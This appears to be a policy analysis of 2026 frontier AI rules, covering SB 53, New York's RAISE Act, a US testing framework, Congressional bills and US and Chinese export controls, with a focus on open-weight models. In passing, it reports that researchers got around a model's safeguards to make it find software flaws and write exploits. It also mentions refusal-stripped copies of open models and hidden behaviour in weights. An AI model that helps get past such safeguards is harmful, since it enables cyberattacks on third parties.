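California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in its amended form on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and New York gives them 72 hours.

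SB 53 defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have lighter duties. New York also applies some requirements only to the larger companies, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

Neither state uses a fraction. Both add the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification:

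original compute + modification compute > 10²⁶.

If a base model took 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another company added 2 × 10²⁴, the resulting model would exceed the 10²⁶ threshold even though the second company contributed only 2% of the total. Under the EU's rule, that company would probably not count as a provider.

It is less clear who is responsible when one company trains the base model and another modifies it. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces the New York definition, which refers to modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". One reading is that anyone who fine-tunes a large enough base model has trained a frontier model, which would eventually include hobbyists. Another is that a developer counts only its own training. The first reading fits the wording slightly better, but it seems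 very unlikely that legislators wanted to regulate someone who spends an afternoon fine-tuning a downloaded model. The revenue tier would at least exempt such people from the heaviest duties.

Composer 2.5 falls below the threshold on either reading, because its entire training, including Moonshot's part, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the state's original text covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, as well as any model distilled from a frontier model. The amendment removed both the cost and distillation tests. Removing the cost test widened the law, since 10²⁶ operations cost only about $56 million at $2 per chip-hour. Removing the distillation test narrowed it, since a distilled model now counts only if its own training is large enough. But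 the state would have struggled to enforce that test, because outsiders can rarely prove distillation.

Neither law exempts open weights. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, so deliberately publishing weights does not breach it. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the state could learn about a powerful in-house model that nobody outside the company can test. The EU's duties apply when a developer places a model on the market. The Commission's guidelines count some internal uses as doing so, such as running a model that is essential to a service for customers, but they less clearly cover a model kept purely for research.

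### The federal testing framework

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing powerful models before release. On 4 August, officials described the resulting voluntary framework to company executives. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the government wanted to test only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and that open-weight models from US companies were exempt. The people Ramkumar spoke to expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. They worried that companies and officials would disagree about what counted as state-of-the-art.

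Ramkumar presents the exemption as part of an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) point out in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the exempt models cost less. Reviews could well delay cheap models that many businesses rely on.

The Japanese trade site クラウド Watch, in *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), called the exemption of open-weight models from US safety review a strange place to draw the line, and it is. Testing before release matters more for open weights because nobody can recall them. UK AISI and CAISI also showed with Kimi K3 that testing an open-weight model in time is feasible. The best defence of the exemption is that it probably did little harm in August, when the open-weight models strongest at hacking were Chinese. It would do more harm if Meta's or Amazon's open models caught up.

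The White House may have reconsidered exempting open-weight models from its testing framework. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) said that officials were reportedly preparing to include powerful open-weight models. The government had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether the exemption was still in place.

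Other critics doubted that the testing was really voluntary. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress described this as "formalizing the practice of government approval". Industry executives told The Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky. If closed models in effect need permission, the exemption gives open-weight developers a much bigger advantage than it would if testing were voluntary.

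*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has three main proposals before it. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in force.

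The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with open weights most directly. It uses the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also counts later modifications. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that sold access to a model for months and then published it, as Meta did with Muse Spark, could not simply rely on its earlier assessment. The bill requires security only for "nonpublic" weights, so it allows for developers publishing their weights.

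The bill also addresses marginal risk by excluding harm from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could cite a textbook or a website but not a rival's open-weight model. This restriction would help with the accumulation of small risks that Wallace and colleagues raised.

The proposed FRONTIER Act places its heaviest duties, including assessments by licensed outside organisations, on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A young open-weight company could publish a very capable model and face much lighter duties. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the regulator could raise the compute threshold. However, the bill does not let it lower the threshold if developers learn to build dangerous models with less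 computing.

Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a stricter bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December (Targeted News Service). It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. For open weights, a refusal after release would come too late to work.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal or external deployment, and the commerce secretary could block a release. According to the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would also create emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The announcement does not mention open weights. An emergency order could shut down a hosted service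 or halt a planned release, but it could not recall weights that had already been released.

The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is unclear how this would apply if someone else had retrained the model first. If courts still held the original developer responsible, the liability could discourage open release more than any explicit restriction in the three bills, because the developer would be liable for conduct it could not see or stop.

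### Three developers under the same rules

The table below applies the rules to Kimi K2.5, Composer 2 and Grok 4.5 as if every rule had been in force when the models came out. It uses the compute estimates given earlier.

| | Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5 | Cursor turns it into Composer 2 | SpaceX and Cursor train Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated operations | 3–6 × 10²⁴ | At least 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4–8 × 10²⁶ |
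| EU AI Act | Basic duties, perhaps reduced by the open-source exemption | Probably a provider, with systemic risk presumed | Provider, with systemic risk presumed |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Too little compute | Too little compute | Full duties for large developers |
| August testing framework | Not an American model | Closed, but probably not state-of-the-art at hacking | Possibly left out for the same reason |
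| FRONTIER Act, July text | Too little compute | Too little compute | Applies, probably with the heaviest duties |

Most of these results depend on the amount of compute, and surprisingly few on whether the model is open. The in-house model is subject to the most duties, and SpaceX can carry them out because it keeps the weights. Cursor can do the same with Composer 2, although it has to rely on Moonshot's account of what went into the base model.

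An open-weight developer whose model exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold is in a worse position because it must report serious incidents that it will often learn of only from the press, a hosting provider or a victim, and it could not fully obey an order to recall the model.

If someone strips the refusals out of a model and posts the result anonymously, the compute tests in effect assign the duties to nobody. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have kept the original developer responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned for less than $10 million, even though the developer had no control over those copies. An open-weight developer can perform its duties only before publication, for example by filtering the training data and running a tampering test. The July text of the FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to placing duties at that stage by tying a risk assessment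 to the release of weights.

European companies can be given a duty they cannot perform. If a foreign developer's licence clearly excludes the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market as the model's provider. A small software firm in Lyon could then have to publish a summary of training data it has never seen.

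## How are the United States and China trying to control models that cross their borders?

In 2026, American and Chinese officials also turned to trade law, which can stop a model from leaving or entering a country. Export rules were designed mainly for goods and technical information that a seller sends to a particular buyer, so they don't easily fit models that stay on their developers' servers or models that anyone can download.

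### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered access by foreign employees working for Anthropic in the United States.

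Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which someone could use to get the models to find unknown software flaws and write working exploits.

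The order did not restrict American users, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell them from foreigners, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed it to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was still restricted. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then, Anthropic had added new safeguards to Fable. A week after the controls ended, Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations.

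Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce had therefore cut off a product worldwide on its own, which was possible only because Anthropic held the weights.

### Is access to a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and on a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

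It is also doubtful that Anthropic exports anything when it answers a prompt. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, a customer who reads Claude's replies never receives its weights or code. The bureau said in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, and in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

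The department would most likely reply that customers can distil a model from its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to compiled software, from which engineers can reconstruct the source code with much effort. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the country do not cover compiled programs, so the possibility of distillation should not be enough to trigger them either. This reading of the rules seems right, although Anthropic's allegations against Alibaba and others suggest that distillation is more than a theoretical risk.

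The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has another theory, that a particular answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This might cover a working weapon design, but the June order restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never decide the question. Other companies that host models would then have little guidance on whether they could receive a similar order.

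### Why published weights are harder to reach

A model's weights fit the legal idea of an export much better than its answers do, because anyone who receives the weights has the technology itself. But American export rules generally exclude material that its owner has published. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule did not apply to published weights. A developer could therefore have needed a licence to send its best model to one foreign customer, but not to post it online for everyone. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

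Closing that gap would mean requiring a licence to publish model weights, which could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should still include protections for speech. An article in Just Security also argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push users in other countries towards Chinese models without necessarily slowing China.

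Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the government has no single company it can order to cut off access. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The clearest one is before release, while the developer still has the only copy. Controls on chips can also make future models harder to train, but they don't affect weights already released.

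Hosting companies could also limit access to models. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, so most will use it through a host. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls and argues that firms providing access to models are often better placed to deal with misuse. An American host can refuse a customer or stop offering a model. But the customer may find a host in another country, and a well-funded attacker can run the model privately. Hosts are therefore better able to stop casual misuse than misuse by a foreign intelligence service.

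### What Washington considered after Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, and within days American officials were discussing penalties for Chinese developers they accused of distilling American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies generally need a licence to supply. Lawfare also reported a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a July letter defending open weights.

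Four months later, officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over the dispute, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The report described a milder idea that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed, requiring American companies that used Chinese models to say so on their websites. Officials hoped this would discourage companies from relying on those models without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

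Putting a company on the Entity List would probably do little to stop Americans from using its models, because the list restricts what Americans supply to the company, not what they download from it. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, when it was called Zhipu. Hugging Face, an American company, still used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to defend itself in 2026.

Treasury sanctions could go further, since they can forbid Americans from doing any business with a company. K3's licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which sanctions on Moonshot could make illegal. GLM-5.3 Flash's MIT licence requires no such agreement, so its users would be in a stronger position than K3's large hosts if Z.ai were sanctioned. They might also be able to rely on an exemption for "informational materials", though it is uncertain whether weights qualify.

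Limits on government purchases are easier to enforce because the government is the customer. Several states and federal agencies barred DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, and a bill introduced that June would stop most federal use of Chinese AI. These limits evidently left gaps, since Reuters found in September 2026 that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

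### Security or protectionism?

Concerns about Chinese models include censorship, help with cyberattacks and sensitive data reaching Beijing. The data concern is strongest when a company sends requests to servers in China and much weaker when it runs downloaded weights itself. Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service agent, told Reuters that it ran the few Chinese models it used only through approved American providers.

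Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that risks remain even then. This is plausible because a model's political slant is partly in its weights, and nobody can rule out hidden behaviour by inspecting the weights. Thomson Reuters told its news agency, Reuters, that it had "substantially retrained" its Qwen model for safety, accuracy and neutrality. Retraining can correct the problems that testers find, but it may miss others.

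China hawks in Washington also worry that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models. Companies can keep the models they have already downloaded, so the main danger is losing access to new ones. A company that repeats its training on each new base model, as C3 AI does, would fall behind without new releases. China is itself debating export limits, which gives this argument some support.

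The charge of protectionism also has a solid basis. Uren described the expected Entity List additions as a way to protect investment in American frontier models. Limits on cheap Chinese models would help OpenAI and Anthropic and raise costs for many of their business customers. The Chinese embassy accused Washington of politicising trade and technology.

A fair test is whether a measure would also apply to an American model with the same flaw. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues for managing the risk from Chinese models like the risk from any other model, through mandatory safety testing. The disclosure plan fails this test, although the test ignores nationality and so would miss the risk of dependence on China. Still, a rule requiring companies to name every base model they build on would inform customers just as well and be harder to dismiss as a trade measure.

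Any disclosure rule would also have to define "use". Composer 2 contains Kimi's retrained weights, so it should clearly count. Olmo 3 contains no Chinese weights, but Ai2 used Qwen and DeepSeek models to write some of its training examples. If that counted, many American models might need a label, and outsiders would have trouble checking which developers had left it off.

Moolenaar and another committee chair have already sent letters questioning Airbnb, Cursor's parent company and DoorDash, whose co-founder had said the company routed some internal tasks through Kimi.

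### China's mixed signals in July

Chinese officials were also considering limits on overseas access to the country's leading models. On 8 July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two people familiar with the meetings said the discussions covered both closed and more open models. The limits might apply only to future models, if officials adopted them at all.

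Two of the sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. In May, a panel of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system for open-source AI. Developers would register basic tools, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or restricted to use within China.

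On 17 July, however, China's leader, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating this statement as the whole policy, because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness with security and control.

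Open releases have served China well so far by putting Chinese models into products around the world and undercutting American developers' prices. They may also bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and they suit start-ups that lack the chips to serve many users while training their next model. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end the policy of allowing open releases, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely, but thinks a model that could threaten Chinese computer systems might.

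### The October proposal

China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry jointly proposed export controls on 40 technologies on 16 October. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the draft targets the strongest models rather than AI in general.

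Companies could not export technologies on the prohibited list, such as AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and would need a licence to export those on the restricted list, which includes AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), China's commerce ministry explained how these rules would apply to different ways of reaching foreign users.

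| How the technology reaches foreign users | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| It is already public, through open-source release or a paper | Not covered |
| A developer newly releases it as open source | Covered, with an automatic licence |
| Foreigners use it through an API, app or website | Not covered |
| A small version runs on the user's own device | Not covered |
| The company installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Covered, but an automatic licence may be available |
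| A restricted model is installed locally abroad in other ways | Covered, with a licence required |

The proposal therefore does not cover weights that are already published, and new open releases would need only a licence, which the ministry says it would grant almost as soon as a developer applied. This is far milder than the July meetings had suggested. A Chinese developer could also find it easier to release a model openly than to install it for one foreign bank. The June order in Washington took roughly the opposite approach, restricting hosted access, which China would leave alone.

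The ministry promised automatic licences for open-source AI but did not say whether they would cover a general model with a prohibited ability, such as being very good at writing malicious code. If they do not, the prohibition could block some future releases. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained to find software flaws, should be exempt because it is already public.

The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Until a final version of the rules takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology to a foreign owner or license it for use abroad. Publishing weights under an open licence could arguably count as licensing them for use abroad. But the interim rules did not stop Moonshot from releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model of the year, on 4 November.

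An automatic licence could still be useful later, because it would give officials a record of new releases and a procedure they could make stricter for a particularly dangerous model. Tightening an existing procedure would be much easier than creating one in a crisis.

### Choosing a base model under these rules

These measures would mainly affect which models companies can get, host and sell in future, not the copies they already have.

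| Measure | Latest reported status | Effect on downloaded copies | Effect on choosing a base |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Withdrawn on 30 June | None, as the weights were never published | Makes hosted models look less dependable |
| Entity List or sanctions | Threatened, but not imposed by 20 November | Copies keep working | Favours licences that need no contract with the developer |
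| Liability for US hosts | Proposed | Private use could continue | Favours companies that can run models themselves |
| US disclosure rule | Under discussion on 20 November | Companies might have to disclose their use | Makes Chinese bases harder to sell to wary customers |
| China's export controls | Comments closed on 15 November | Public weights are exempt | Adds some doubt about future Chinese models |

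The threat of American measures may influence companies even if the government never adopts them. A company that sells to federal agencies has good reason to avoid a Chinese base model now, because if it had to replace the model later, it would have to repeat its training. It has more American models to choose from than it did a year ago, including Amazon's Ergo and Meta's Muse Spark Open. Ergo is probably close enough to K3.1 Pro overall for many businesses, though its weaker results on Terminal-Bench might put off a company that makes coding tools.

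In June, a foreign company could have lost access to Fable 5 overnight because of a letter from the US government, while any Chinese weights it had downloaded would have kept working. American export controls on hosted models therefore give foreign customers a reason to prefer open weights, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. A company could avoid depending on another country's weights by training its own model from scratch, but few could afford to do that at the frontier.
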